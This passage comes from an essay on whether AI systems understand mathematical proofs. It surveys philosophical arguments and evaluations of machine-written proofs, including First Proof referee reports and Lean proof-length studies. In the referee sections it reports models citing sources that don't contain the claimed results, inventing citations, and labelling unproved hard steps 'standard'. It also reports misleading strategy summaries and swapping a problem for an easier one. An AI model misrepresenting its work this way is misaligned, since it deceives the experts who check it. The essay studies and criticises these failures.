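The argument depends heavily on treating people differently from models. If past success can't show that a model has learned addition, past agreement can't strictly show that a person has either, yet long experience is half the reason for trusting people. Tanswell and Berg say they are making a comparison and are not sceptics about mathematical knowledge in general. If so, the evidence about models matters, and much of theirs is old. They mention early models that could prove √2 irrational but often failed with √3, and a study in which GPT-4 did badly on logic puzzles. Systems that prove open conjectures have used the ordinary concepts correctly in a great many new situations. People and models still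 differ in biology, but it's unclear how much that should count against a long record of agreement.

Their point about human checking is stronger. They use Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for an arrangement in which the machine does the thinking and a person watches for mistakes. Referees often judge a proof by its general idea and by whether its methods suit the problem, and they know where people tend to make mistakes. But a model may make an error in a routine line that no competent mathematician would get wrong, surrounded by confident prose. Readers find it harder to stay alert as such errors become rarer.

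The argument is much weaker for formal proofs. If a model wrote 2 + 2 = 5 on line 1,389, Lean's kernel would reject it, because Lean has its own definition of addition. Tanswell and Berg worry that a model might translate an informal proof into a formal one that proves something trivial or brings in extra assumptions. They think a person would then have to go through the formal proof, which may be no easier than reading the informal one. But a person can catch these errors by reading only the formal statement, its definitions and the list of axioms.

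Tanswell and Berg's argument, which assumes that language models don't follow rules, is about what other people are entitled to conclude from a model's output. Even if all the premises were true, they wouldn't show that the model fails to understand. A mathematician whose word nobody trusts may still understand her own theorem very well.

### Whether grasping needs consciousness

Another argument is that understanding a proof requires grasping how it works, that grasping is a conscious experience, and that computers have no conscious experiences, so they can't understand proofs.

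David Bourget defends the link between grasping and experience in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (2017). A person who has never seen colours can believe that ripe tomatoes are red, because other people say so, without really grasping it. Bourget argues that differences in conscious experience explain what is missing better than differences in the inferences a person can make.

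Colour may be a special case, however, because grasping what red is may just mean knowing what it looks like. It's less obvious which experience someone would need to grasp that 6 divides n³ − n. Chen and colleagues discuss an example closer to mathematics. A person may know that the Sun is 1.3 million times the size of the Earth but understand this more deeply after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. But seeing them also helps the person do new things, such as notice at once that a drawing of the solar system is badly out of scale, so the example doesn't show whether the experience matters for its own sake or for what the person can do afterwards. Similarly, Chen and colleagues suggest that people may be able to form the right idea of love only by experiencing it, but that their understanding may consist of the idea rather than the experience.

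The mathematician and philosopher Gian-Carlo Rota wanted philosophers to describe proof as mathematicians experience it. In *The Phenomenology of Mathematical Proof* (1997), he too separated verifying a theorem from knowing the reason for it. In a companion essay on mathematical beauty, he wrote that mathematicians are really looking for enlightenment, which comes in degrees and which formal logic doesn't record. His descriptions show that understanding and experience usually go together in mathematicians, but they leave open whether one could occur without the other.

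People sometimes have the feeling of understanding a proof without understanding it, or the reverse. The student who was sure that 24 divides n⁴ − n had only the feeling. So, presumably, did many readers of Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians accepted for eleven years until Percy Heawood found a serious gap in it. A lecturer who has taught a proof thirty times, however, may explain it and answer questions about it while thinking about something else, without the feeling. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove report wide agreement that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

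Bourget can defend his view against these cases. Kempe's readers felt satisfied, but Bourget is talking about having the content itself consciously in mind, and a satisfied reader may not have had the right content in mind. He could also say that the lecturer counts as understanding the proof because she could bring it to mind if she paid attention. But these replies make the view harder to test, because the lecturer need not be having the experience and Kempe's readers could wrongly think they had it.

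The argument also depends on the claim that computers have no experiences, which nobody has established. Hadari and Koberda warn against treating the question of machine consciousness as resolved. While that question remains open, the argument shows at most that we don't know whether any machine grasps a proof in Bourget's sense.

### Tracking a proof without understanding it

Gupta and Pruthi argue, more narrowly, that a network can have a world model of a proof without understanding the proof. A world model is an internal representation that keeps track of objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. Some AI researchers take a world model as a sign that a network understands what it represents. In the case of a proof, the states would be what the author has established so far, and the rules would be those of logic. Gupta and Pruthi argue that keeping track of these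 amounts to verifying the proof, which falls short of understanding it for the reason Poincaré gave.

Lean tracks a proof without error and can display exactly what is left to prove after each line. Yet hardly anyone would say that it understands the proof about odd squares.

Gupta and Pruthi use Zagier's proof about sums of two squares to illustrate three of Avigad's abilities that a system lacks if it only tracks the steps. Such a system can confirm that the first pairing leaves exactly one triple unpaired. But it can't recognise that this is the crucial point and that checking that the pairing works is routine. It also can't explain why anyone would choose those triples, or summarise the strategy.

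Douglas Hofstadter imagined a computer built out of dominoes that stand up again after they fall. To find out whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in a row and tips the first one. A particular line of dominoes will fall if the machine finds a divisor, but with 641 it never does. Someone who has tracked every domino could explain this by saying that none of the line's neighbours fell either, which is true but not very helpful. The helpful explanation is that 641 is prime, a fact that no domino's position represents.

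One objection is that the world model could include more abstract states, such as "641 is prime" or "this is the key step". Gupta and Pruthi answer that the idea would then explain nothing, because any failure to account for understanding could be fixed by adding another state. They describe this as putting the understanding into the states.

That is a good reply to anyone who offers world models as a general theory of understanding, but it is less effective against a claim about one particular network. The claim that a network represents primality could turn out to be false, because researchers can look for the representation and fail to find it. Gupta and Pruthi say that they aren't arguing that AI systems can't understand. They reject the step from tracking to understanding, so a system could still show its understanding in other ways, including through the abilities they list.

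### What tests of behaviour could settle

Chen and colleagues distinguish what understanding consists of from what is evidence for it. On the ability account, being able to answer a wide range of new questions about a proof is part of understanding it. If understanding instead consists of having the right internal representation, a system's answers are indirect evidence, and researchers would also want to look inside the model.

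A behavioural test is most relevant to the argument about step-by-step tracking. An examiner can ask for the key point of a proof, the purpose of a lemma or the effect of dropping an assumption. A system that only tracks steps should fail these questions, so one that answers them correctly for proofs it hasn't seen before must be doing more. The same questions test whether a computer has the abilities that Delarivière and Van Kerkhove have in mind.

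Tests can only partly answer the rule-following argument. They can show that a model is using a deviant concept, and success in many unfamiliar settings makes hidden deviance less likely. However, any finite set of test results fits more than one rule, so tests cannot guarantee that the model is following the intended one.

Tests of behaviour can't settle the dispute over the Chinese room, because Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Such tests could show that a particular system relies on stored answers, as the table of falling times does, but Searle's argument also applies to programs that calculate new ones.

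These tests also cannot settle whether a system experiences grasping a proof. Language models learn from texts in which people describe moments of insight, so a model could describe one convincingly whether or not it had any experience. Chen and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted way to measure subjective experience.

Finding that a system understands a proof in the ability sense therefore doesn't establish whether it has experiences or moral status. It could have every ability on Avigad's list and feel nothing. Failing the tests wouldn't show that it feels nothing either, since a baby can feel pain but can't follow a proof.

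## What expert readers say about machine-written proofs

Mathematicians who read machine-written proofs often accept them as valid but still dislike them. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), the MIT mathematician Cohn writes that current models are much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. He finds the proofs often "cryptic, messy, ad hoc, poorly motivated" and needlessly complicated, though they may be correct and contain important new ideas. He thinks a solution's main value is the understanding it provides, so he considers an impenetrable one barely progress at all. He adds that human work often goes through a messy stage too, but that mathematicians try hard not to leave it there.

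### The First Proof referees

Cohn gives a general impression, but the most systematic evidence about particular proofs comes from First Proof, in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems that people have solved but whose solutions are not yet published. Anyone could post machine solutions to the first batch, in February 2026, and the Harvard Mathematics Department reports that some were nearly impossible to check for correctness.

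The organisers ran the second batch themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten problems to four systems and recruited about 30 experts to referee the 39 resulting solutions. At least two referees read each solution. The editors then judged five solutions essentially flawless and twelve in need of minor revisions, and counted both groups as passes. Three needed major revisions, and the editors rejected the other nineteen. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, calls grading such solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

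Three of the four systems relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI's entry was the model alone. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and a system from UCLA were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and make it check and revise its work. The fourth system, from Princeton, was a harness for a Google model.

The grades mostly measure validity. The editors told the referees that a correct and comprehensible solution should never fall below "minor revisions", however bad the exposition, so the experts' views on the writing appear only in their comments. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately in the third batch. First Proof (2026) reported in October that ProofCouncil, using newer models, had solved nine of the ten new problems, but that a third of its answers had a negative average score for exposition.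 Since only one answer was wrong, at least two of the badly written ones were correct. The second batch had no such score, so these results don't show whether the writing had improved. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two batches because the problems and the scoring changed.

### Missing motivation

All three referees found two solutions to a lattice problem in the second batch correct and complete. One referee still found the UCLA system's arguments so interleaved and unmotivated that they were hard to check line by line. Another thought they were fairly routine to check but gave little conceptual insight. OpenAI's solution followed the same general strategy as the human one, but "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". These readers could confirm the steps without seeing why anyone would take them in that order, which Poincaré said was not enough for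 most people.

When a system does describe its plan, the description is sometimes wrong. ProofCouncil's correct solution to the first problem, in computability theory, includes a summary of the strategy that one referee called misleading at best and possibly false. The proof is still valid because it doesn't depend on the summary, but a reader trying to reconstruct the plan would have done better without it.

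The most detailed account of trying to read a machine-written proof is *Even more on AI and math*, a June 2026 blog post. Its author had posed an open problem in theoretical computer science in 2015. Ryan O'Donnell, a colleague who works in a different part of the field, gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and suggested that it first try to prove the problem NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in a large, well-studied class. After nearly an hour, the model returned a proof more than seven pages long.

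The researcher who had posed the problem struggled to see the intuition behind the proof or to remember all its notation. O'Donnell and the researcher both used ChatGPT to look for errors and found none. The researcher decided it would be easier to prove the result independently than to understand the machine's proof. The new proof is two pages long and establishes a slightly stronger result.

The researcher had some advantages over the model by then. They already knew the answer and may have gained some intuition from the machine proof. Their two-page proof also resembles their earlier work, and people usually find their own proofs easier to remember. Still, the shorter proof shows that the theorem didn't need seven pages of heavy notation.

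The researcher says the model "powered through" where most people would have decided that the argument was getting too complicated and looked for a simpler one. Mohammed Abouzaid, another First Proof organiser, described a similar case to Scientific American, in which a system completed an approach that the problem's authors had thought of but found too tedious. Mathematicians who dread a long calculation have a reason to look for an idea that avoids it, but a model that can calculate for hours has less need of such an idea, so readers of its proof get the long calculation instead.

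### Padding, irrelevant detail and notation

For the first problem, the UCLA system and OpenAI's model found similar arguments but wrote them up very differently. Referees found the UCLA version so pedantic in places that they lost the train of thought. It proved statements no mathematician would bother to prove and introduced unnecessary notation. They thought OpenAI's version was well written, perhaps slightly better than a typical human solution. Both systems used GPT-5.5 Pro, so a model can write up an argument badly even when it is able to present it well.

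Other comments in the report by Abouzaid and colleagues identify specific material that the solutions didn't need. In a correct solution to a combinatorics problem, the UCLA system justified a step with the equation (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. On a geometry problem, it proved a weaker theorem than the one requested and worked at length on an estimate it never used. The Princeton system added an unnecessary assumption to the first problem, then devoted most of its solution to verifying it. The editors rejected the last two solutions for mathematical reasons, but the irrelevant material also made them longer to read.

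Both excessive and careless notation cause trouble. The UCLA system gave one quantity in the combinatorics solution two names, "maj" and "m". In a topology solution it used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it, and the referees had to guess that it meant a condition from the problem statement. With that reading the proof was valid, but the referees agreed it was far too long and not fit to publish as written.

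Machine proofs can also omit figures that would help the reader. None of the solutions to the topology problem or to a problem about Möbius bands included a figure, although mathematicians in both areas expect them. A simple construction can be hard to follow in words alone, so cutting a difficult text doesn't always make it clearer.

### Easy steps in full, hard steps skipped

Najib Idrissi, a mathematician who regularly uses language models in his research, complains in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that models spend whole paragraphs on elementary matters and leave the main idea "hidden in a turn of phrase". A patient reader can find and expand a hidden idea, but in many of the First Proof solutions the key point was missing. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the systems tended to work out routine parts in detail and gloss over the hardest steps, either by calling them standard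 or by citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result.

In one of the problems, some non-negative weights add up to 1, and each is switched on independently with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights are, the total of those switched on is at least p with probability at least p. The value p = 0.6 fails because two weights of ½ reach a total of 0.6 only if both are on, which happens with probability 0.36.

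The difficult range is p up to 1/3. The UCLA system and OpenAI's model each reduced this range to two lemmas, which they attributed to the literature, but the referees found that the cited sources didn't support the lemmas. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of the UCLA system's lemmas and noticed that a slightly weaker form of one of OpenAI's is a known open conjecture. On another problem, OpenAI's model cited a theorem that was essentially the one it had been asked to prove. It attributed the theorem to a paper by the person who had set the problem, but the paper contains no such result.

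We can learn more about how the systems write from how they present these gaps than from where the gaps occur, because any failed proof is likely to fail at its hardest step. A reader who trusts the word "standard" may not notice that anything is missing. In a solution about a randomly disturbed equation, OpenAI's model correctly identified the key point but misquoted a theorem to justify it. The editors thought that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. Identifying the key point is one of the abilities on Avigad's list, and the model did so here without being able to prove that point.

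An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, observed the same behaviour while building a system for research-level proofs. Models often recognised what they needed to prove but skipped it with phrases such as "it is straightforward to verify", while reproving well-known lemmas at length. The paper lists this as one of seven failure modes. Models also invent citations, replace the problem with an easier one, and abandon a plan when they reach a difficult step. The other three arise when developers let a model judge its own proof, give one checker too many things to check, or rely on a single model with its particular blind spots.

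To prevent skipped steps, QED makes the model tag every difficult original step and write it out in full. A separate checker then looks for vague words inside the tags and for difficult steps that have no tag. An and colleagues removed the tagging requirement for two probability problems that each needed an upper and a lower bound. The model worked out the easier lower bound and only sketched the upper one.

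That test covered just two problems, but it also shows that a longer proof can be better. Without a separate planning stage, QED never solved either problem completely, and its manuscripts had at most 10 pages. With planning, it produced proofs of 20 and 15 pages that an expert accepted, and much of the extra length covered the hard step.

### Favourable readings

The First Proof referees also admired some machine proofs. One problem was to determine whether a certain random process could have more than one long-run equilibrium. ProofCouncil proved that it couldn't, using a different approach from the human solution and a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless, although they wanted the role of its main lemma explained earlier. For the Möbius band problem, ProofCouncil surprised the referees with a construction from six triangles. Once they had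 disentangled it, they were impressed by how comprehensible it was without figures.

All four systems solved the topology problem. One referee called ProofCouncil's solution "the closest facsimile" to something a mathematician might write, and another ranked OpenAI's among the two best written. A referee described the UCLA system's solution as the least like a mathematician's. So these experts distinguished between machine texts rather than simply disliking them all.

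An and colleagues tried QED on 18 research projects, and it solved five. One was a theorem in algebraic geometry that the mathematician who proposed it had already proved but not published. QED's proof was different, and the mathematician called it "elementary and elegant". Its main idea was to recognise an abstract map as a residue, a familiar object from complex analysis. The mathematician said this gave a new point of view on the theorem, and so praised the proof for what it explains as well as for its correctness.

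The closest comparison of human and machine proofs of the same theorems is in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (Le Duc and Liberti, 2025). Le Duc and Liberti used one copy of GPT-5 to write proofs and others to criticise them, then compared the results with human solutions to five problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Problem | How the arguments compare | How they read |
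|---|---|---|
| 1 | Different; the machine missed a shortcut | The human proof is much shorter |
| 2 | Different; the human proof uses geometry and the machine proof uses algebra | The human proof is more compact and geometrically clearer |
| 3 | Same overall structure | The human proof is more compact but leaves more to the reader |
| 4 | Almost the same | They differ only in minor details |
| 5 | Essentially the same | The human proof is neater, but the machine's extra detail makes the inferences easier to follow |

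The model used algebra in problem 2 because Le Duc and Liberti had told it to handle geometry that way. In problem 5, both proofs state that a certain value is unique, but only the machine proof proves this. Detail that irritates a specialist as padding may be useful to another reader.

The comparison has limits. Le Duc and Liberti built the system and knew which proofs were its own. When they published, Lean had certified only the proof for problem 3, and they warned readers not to assume yet that any proof in the paper was correct. Olympiad problems also have fairly short solutions, so a model has fewer chances to go wrong than it does on a research problem.

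The researcher who gave up on the seven-page proof had a better experience with ChatGPT as a reader. The model reviewed the two-page replacement and pointed out places that needed more precision, and the researcher was impressed by its "apparent depth of understanding of the proof". If that impression was right, the model understood someone else's argument better than it explained its own.

### Weighing the reports

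None of these reports compares machine proofs with human ones under equal conditions. In First Proof, random animal names hid which system had written each solution, but the referees knew that all the solutions came from machines. In some comments, they judged a text by how closely it resembled a mathematician's. Nobody knows how often they would have made the same complaints about a colleague's work, because they had no human solutions for comparison.

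The human solutions had also been edited more. An expert had refereed each one, and some authors revised theirs in response, whereas each system had a single attempt. Mathematicians now sometimes edit machine-written proofs too. The main proof in *Solution of Laczkovich's Lipschitz mapping problem* (2026) came from GPT-6 Astra in October, and the author rewrote it to make it easier to understand. A reader of the published version would therefore be judging the author's writing as well as the machine's argument.

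A model's instructions also affect how it writes proofs. OpenAI told its model to give complete proofs or careful citations for every intermediate statement, but didn't mention motivation. A model that follows such instructions literally will produce a lot of routine detail.

The cases aren't a representative sample either. People are more likely to blog about a proof that was unusually painful or good. An and colleagues published their experts' comments on the five projects that QED solved, and these are naturally more favourable than comments on its failures would have been. First Proof chose its problems more systematically, but required each to have a short human proof, of at most 8 pages in the second batch and 12 in the third. Its referees' comments are therefore weak evidence about texts like the 166-page Navier-Stokes manuscript.

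Some of the hostility is about missing attribution, which is a serious complaint but doesn't make a proof harder to follow. Several solutions to the Möbius band problem closely followed a paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem, and ProofCouncil's solution even reused his labels without citing him. One referee, whose identity the editors say readers can deduce, found it "pretty shocking" that the UCLA system cited other papers but not "mine".

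Mathematicians' wider dispute with AI companies could also affect how charitably people read machine-written proofs. On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes proof, a group of Fields Medalists published an open letter describing a "severe misalignment" between the companies and mathematicians. Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, reports that 8,000 people have endorsed the letter. Weinreich, who wants mathematicians to reject AI entirely, objects that company donations helped fund research grants to First Proof's referees. Any influence from the money would presumably have made the referees more lenient, yet the editors rejected almost half the solutions.

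The specific complaints are the most reliable. First Proof published all the solutions, so anyone can check whether the UCLA system defined "admissible" or needed to explain that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. Complaints that a proof is inelegant or poorly motivated are more subjective, and knowing that a machine wrote the proof could influence them.

A blinded comparison could build on First Proof. The organisers have a human solution to every problem, so they could typeset these like the machine solutions, give them animal names and mix the two sets. They would have to compare only first drafts or only edited texts, and choose the machine proofs at random from those already found valid. Each referee should read only one proof of a given theorem, because reading one makes the next easier to follow. Problem authors couldn't referee their own problems, and someone other than the referees should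 assess the citations.

The referees would need separate scales for motivation, padding, notation and the treatment of hard steps. They should also record how long they took and answer questions about the proof's plan, since a reader can enjoy a proof without understanding it. At the end they should guess who wrote each text. If they usually guess correctly, the blinding has failed. Odd phrases might reveal the author, such as "it structurally mandates", which one referee singled out.

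The organisers could test whether readers struggle with the argument or the prose by having people rewrite some of the machine proofs and models rewrite some of the human ones. If readers still struggled with a machine proof after a good mathematician had rewritten it, the difficulty would lie in the argument.

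## Measurements of length, waste and style in machine proofs

Referees who complain about padding usually know that a machine wrote the proof, which could bias them. Counting steps with a program avoids this bias. Five studies published in 2026 used programs to measure proofs, three of them on Lean proofs and two on proofs in prose. Four of the five compare the length of machine and human proofs, and their results range from no difference to a factor of about twenty. Much of this variation comes from what each study counts and which human proofs it chose.

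### Claims that save no space

Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measures waste in Lean proofs by looking at the intermediate claims inside them. An author introduces such a claim with the command `have`. This proof, adapted from Aryal's toy example, shows that if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z + 1:

```
theorem le_plus_one (x y z : ℕ) (hxy : x ≤ y) (hyz : y ≤ z) : x ≤ z + 1 := by
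  have hxz : x ≤ z := le_trans hxy hyz
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le hxz
```

The second line proves x ≤ z and names this claim `hxz`. The third line uses it once. The author could have left out the second line and written `le_trans hxy hyz` in place of `hxz`.

Lean turns these commands into a proof term, a tree in which each node is one elementary step, and the kernel checks that tree. Aryal measures a proof's size by its number of nodes. Suppose an author can prove a claim in 10 nodes and needs it three times. Writing out the argument each time takes 30 nodes. Naming the claim takes 10 nodes for the argument, 3 for the references and 1 for the name, or 14 in all. If the author needs the claim only once, naming it takes 12 nodes instead of 10. In general, if a claim takes p nodes to prove and is used u times, naming it saves nodes only if (u − 1)p > u + 1.

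Aryal's program calculates how large each proof would be with every claim written out in full wherever the proof uses it. The written-out version is smaller than the original in 40% of OpenAI's proofs, compared with 13% in Mathlib. The OpenAI proofs come from 96 Lean projects that Aryal drew at random from the 524 in the company's October release. Aryal left out proofs of fewer than 10 steps and compared about 26,000 from OpenAI with 143,000 from Mathlib.

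These surplus claims save no space, but most still have a role in the argument. OpenAI's proofs use 82% of their claims exactly once and never use 2%, compared with 74% and 1% in Mathlib. The 40% also includes proofs that are larger by only a node or two. Aryal's averages imply that OpenAI's proofs are about 5% larger than they would be with only the claims that save space, and that Mathlib's are about 1% larger.

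A claim that saves no space may still help a reader. The factoring proof that 6 divides n³ − n first shows that 2 divides the product, then that 3 does, and uses each fact once. Naming the two facts in Lean makes the proof term larger but shows the reader the plan. Aryal's count doesn't distinguish a claim like this from a pointless one.

### Arguments that the author repeated

Authors can also waste space by repeating an argument they could have named. To measure this, Aryal starts from the version with every claim written out and has a program search it for repeated pieces.

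Suppose this version has 64 nodes. Two different 10-node arguments appear three times each, and 4 nodes are left over. Naming one argument replaces its 30 nodes with 14, which shrinks the proof to 48 nodes. Naming both shrinks it to 32. Aryal measures the saving in bits, where one bit means halving the size. An author who named only one argument saved log₂(64/48) ≈ 0.42 bits out of a possible log₂(64/32) = 1 bit. The realized compression, the share of the available saving that the author obtained, is therefore 42%. For a whole library, Aryal divides the total bits saved by the total bits available.

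Surplus claims don't lower this figure, because the calculation excludes any claim that saves nothing. The two measures therefore detect different faults, and OpenAI's proofs score worse than Mathlib's on both.

| Lean proofs | Larger with their claims than without | Realized compression | Realized compression in proofs without automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 13% | 73% | 86% |
| Two human research efforts | 26% | 61% | 82% |
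| OpenAI | 40% | 31% | 55% |
| Sphere packing, by Math Inc's system Gauss | 50% | 14% | 33% |
| Putnam competition, by Axiom's system AxiomProver | 67% | 30% | – |

The human research efforts are formalizations of Carleson's theorem, on the convergence of Fourier series, and of sphere eversion, the turning of a sphere inside out. Aryal added them because these teams, like OpenAI, were trying to establish particular results, whereas Mathlib's reviewers polish proofs before accepting them. The figures for these efforts are less certain because they provide only 11 projects.

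Lemmas can in principle save an enormous amount of space. In 1984 the logician George Boolos described an inference that can be proved in a few pages with lemmas, but whose proof without them would not fit in the physical universe. In Aryal's sample, the possible savings are far smaller. Naming every repeated piece worth naming and removing surplus claims would make OpenAI's proofs only about 10% smaller on average, and Mathlib's about 2%. A reader would hardly notice either change, so these kinds of waste can't explain referees' complaints that machine proofs are far too long.

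Some of the largest savings that authors missed are in Mathlib. One theorem there states that the determinant of a certain 8 × 8 matrix is 1. Written out in full, its proof has 561,653 nodes, and the claims its author stated within it do not shorten it. An automatic command produced the same piece of argument many times, and naming the repeated pieces would reduce the proof to 21,052 nodes.

Aryal's program treats two pieces as the same only if they match exactly. Mathematicians usually state a lemma in general form, such as "one of any two consecutive integers is even", and apply it to different cases. If an author proved this separately for n and for n + 7, the program would find no repetition, even though one general lemma would have covered both.

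### How much comes from automation

A single command such as `ring`, or `omega` for arithmetic with whole numbers, may add many nodes to the proof term. Aryal calls the steps it adds a certificate. OpenAI's proofs call such commands in 21% of cases, compared with 4% in Mathlib, and certificates make up 32% of their steps, compared with 9% in Mathlib.

The median OpenAI project has 27 steps per theorem and the median Mathlib project has 18.5. Aryal attributes most of the extra length to automation, but the evidence for "most" is not very strong. A randomly chosen OpenAI project has longer proofs than a randomly chosen Mathlib project 87% of the time. When Aryal left out every proof that calls automation, this fell to 73%, still well above the 50% expected if there were no difference.

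Automation hardly affects the surplus claims, since the excess of OpenAI's proofs over Mathlib's is about as large without it. It affects realized compression more, because certificates contain many repeated pieces that no author could have named. Without them, the gap narrows from 31% against 73% to 55% against 86%.

Aryal also compared the style of the proofs. The program erased all names from the proof terms, kept only the general form of each step, and recorded how often each kind of step occurs. By this measure, OpenAI's proofs differ from Mathlib's 5.8 times as much as random samples of Mathlib differ from the rest of it. Counting each certificate as a single step reduces this to 3.7 times. The same adjustment lowers the figure for the human research projects from 1.8 to 1.1, which is within the range of chance. OpenAI's proofs therefore have a style of their own that automation doesn't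 explain, although Aryal did not control for subject matter in this comparison. One remaining difference is their long chains of inequalities, which may be common in the areas the company chose.

In a simpler test, Aryal trained a small language model on Mathlib's source code to predict each token from the previous four, then measured how badly it predicted other code. The model needed 7.00 bits per token for OpenAI's code and 5.15 for Mathlib's own, but about three quarters of the gap came from the names of lemmas, definitions and assumptions. It needed 6.67 bits for human research code. For the parts of that code written for later inclusion in Mathlib, it needed 5.15, the same as for Mathlib itself, so the test mainly measures how closely an author follows Mathlib's conventions.

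### Lemmas that other authors can use

A claim made with `have` can be used only inside the same proof, so an author who wants to use it in other proofs has to state it as a separate lemma. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues argue that this kind of reuse distinguishes the mathematics people value from the far larger set of valid deductions. Layers of definitions, lemmas and theorems let people state briefly what would take vastly more symbols to write out in full.

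Compression debt measures how much of a proof its author wrote out in full instead of splitting into named lemmas that later work can use. Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026), an article written by an AI system, summarises the December paper that introduced the measure. The paper compares 192 main theorems from OpenAI's agents with the main theorems of 51 human-led projects and 156,127 theorems from Mathlib. Among theorems with statements of similar length, the agents' proofs have far more compression debt and are about twenty times as long.

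But statements of similar length can differ greatly in difficulty. Fermat's Last Theorem and the theorem that 6 divides n³ − n each fit on one line. OpenAI gave its model open problems, while much of Mathlib is textbook mathematics that people have had decades to simplify. The main theorems of the human-led projects are a fairer comparison, but Barlark doesn't give a separate figure for them.

The paper also finds that both people and agents are less likely to build on a theorem with high compression debt. For theorems of a given length, the ones agents choose have the same debt as the ones people choose, even though what agents write differs from what people write. High debt may not be the reason a theorem goes unused, since a project's main theorem is often its end point and few later authors may need it.

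According to Barlark, later review and maintenance shorten human proofs by only a few percent over several years. At that rate, maintenance would barely reduce a twentyfold difference in length between machine and human proofs, though machine proofs may have more that people can easily cut.

*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compares whole libraries and leaves out projects aimed at a single theorem. It covers three human-written libraries (Mathlib, CSLib for computer science and PhysLib for physics) and four that AI systems wrote with little or no line-by-line human review. Median proof length ranges from 22 to 49 tokens across the AI-written libraries and from 10 to 17 across the human-written ones. In the two AI-written libraries that reuse the least, at least half of the text belongs to lemmas and other declarations that the library uses exactly once, compared with 31% in Mathlib.

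| | Claims inside proofs, per theorem | Private declarations | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three human-written libraries | 0.21–0.64 | 1–4% | 5.4–10.7% |
| Four AI-written libraries | 0.81–3.22 | 14–37% | 0.8–3.2% |
| Mathlib's one-off proofs | 0.89 | 3.3% | 6.4% |

A private declaration is a definition or theorem that its author has made unavailable to other files. An instance records in Lean that an object has a certain structure. For example, once an author has registered the integers as a ring, every general theorem about rings applies to the integers automatically. An author's use of each affects how easily others can build on the work.

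The last row comes from a separate collection of proofs that Mathlib's contributors don't expect anyone to build on. Although people write and review these proofs, they contain about as many inner claims as proofs in the least extreme AI-written libraries. Part of the pattern therefore comes from writing a proof for its own sake. But the one-off proofs resemble the rest of Mathlib in how many private declarations and instances they contain, so purpose doesn't explain why AI-written libraries differ from Mathlib on those two measures.

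Asher and Pellegrino also have evidence against purpose as an explanation for the extra claims. Theorems that other work uses contain more claims than theorems that nothing else in the library uses, 3.47 against 2.17 in the AI-written library Atlas and 0.28 against 0.09 in Mathlib. If the extra claims came from aiming at particular results, they might be concentrated in the unused theorems instead. This evidence is weaker than that from the one-off proofs, because someone in a hurry to reach a final theorem may write the supporting lemmas hastily too.

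The number of inner claims per theorem also varies widely by subject, from 0.03 to 0.52 across Mathlib's own areas. The best control for this is to compare CSLib with CSLib Frontier, an AI-written library that builds on CSLib and covers the same subject. CSLib has 0.31 inner claims per theorem and CSLib Frontier has 1.61, but the two also differ in size and aim. Asher and Pellegrino count a library as human-written if people review every contribution, even if AI tools drafted some of it, so their results may reflect review as much as authorship.

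### Wordiness in prose proofs

A program can count the nodes of a Lean proof exactly, but deciding which words in a prose proof are superfluous takes judgment. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) use a language model to shorten each proof as much as possible without changing the logical argument, then divide the original word count by the new one. A proof cut from 700 words to 200 has a ratio of 3.5, which was the average for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the least concise of the 13 models in their main comparison. Gemini often restated the goal, defined steps in great detail and repeated the result before giving the final answer.

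If the model shortened the padded proof that 6 divides n³ − n, it would remove the lines about odd functions but have to keep the six cases, because replacing them with the factoring proof would change the argument. A ratio near 1 therefore means the text has little to cut, though a much simpler argument may exist.

The ratio is one of five measures in their benchmark, ProofRank, which consists of 382 competition problems at high-school level.

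| Measure | How the study determines it |
|---|---|
| Conciseness | Compares the shortening ratios of two proofs, and counts ratios within 10% of each other as a tie |
| Computational ease | A judge model chooses which of two proofs relies less on calculation and case-checking |
| Cognitive simplicity | A judge model chooses which of two proofs is easier to follow |
| Diversity | A model groups up to four correct solutions from the same system by technique |
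| Adaptivity | A judge model checks whether a system can solve the problem correctly by a requested technique |

The diversity score is the entropy −Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ, where Pᵢ is the share of a system's solutions that use technique i. A system that proved our theorem twice by factoring and twice by remainders would score log 2 ≈ 0.69, while one that used factoring all four times would score 0.

The study compares two systems only on problems that both solved, except when measuring adaptivity. Without this rule, a weak system could gain rating points by giving a short, simple but wrong argument. When Petrov and colleagues dropped the rule as a check, the five most accurate systems lost points in 18 of 20 cases.

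More accurate systems don't reliably write more concisely. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 71% of the problems and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 72%, but DeepSeek had the highest rating for conciseness and Gemini had the second-lowest. The rank correlation between accuracy and each measure except adaptivity was between 0.2 and 0.4, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. For adaptivity it was 0.89, because a system has to solve the problem correctly to score on that measure at all. The three most accurate systems took the top ratings on four of the five measures, so accuracy and quality aren't entirely unrelated.

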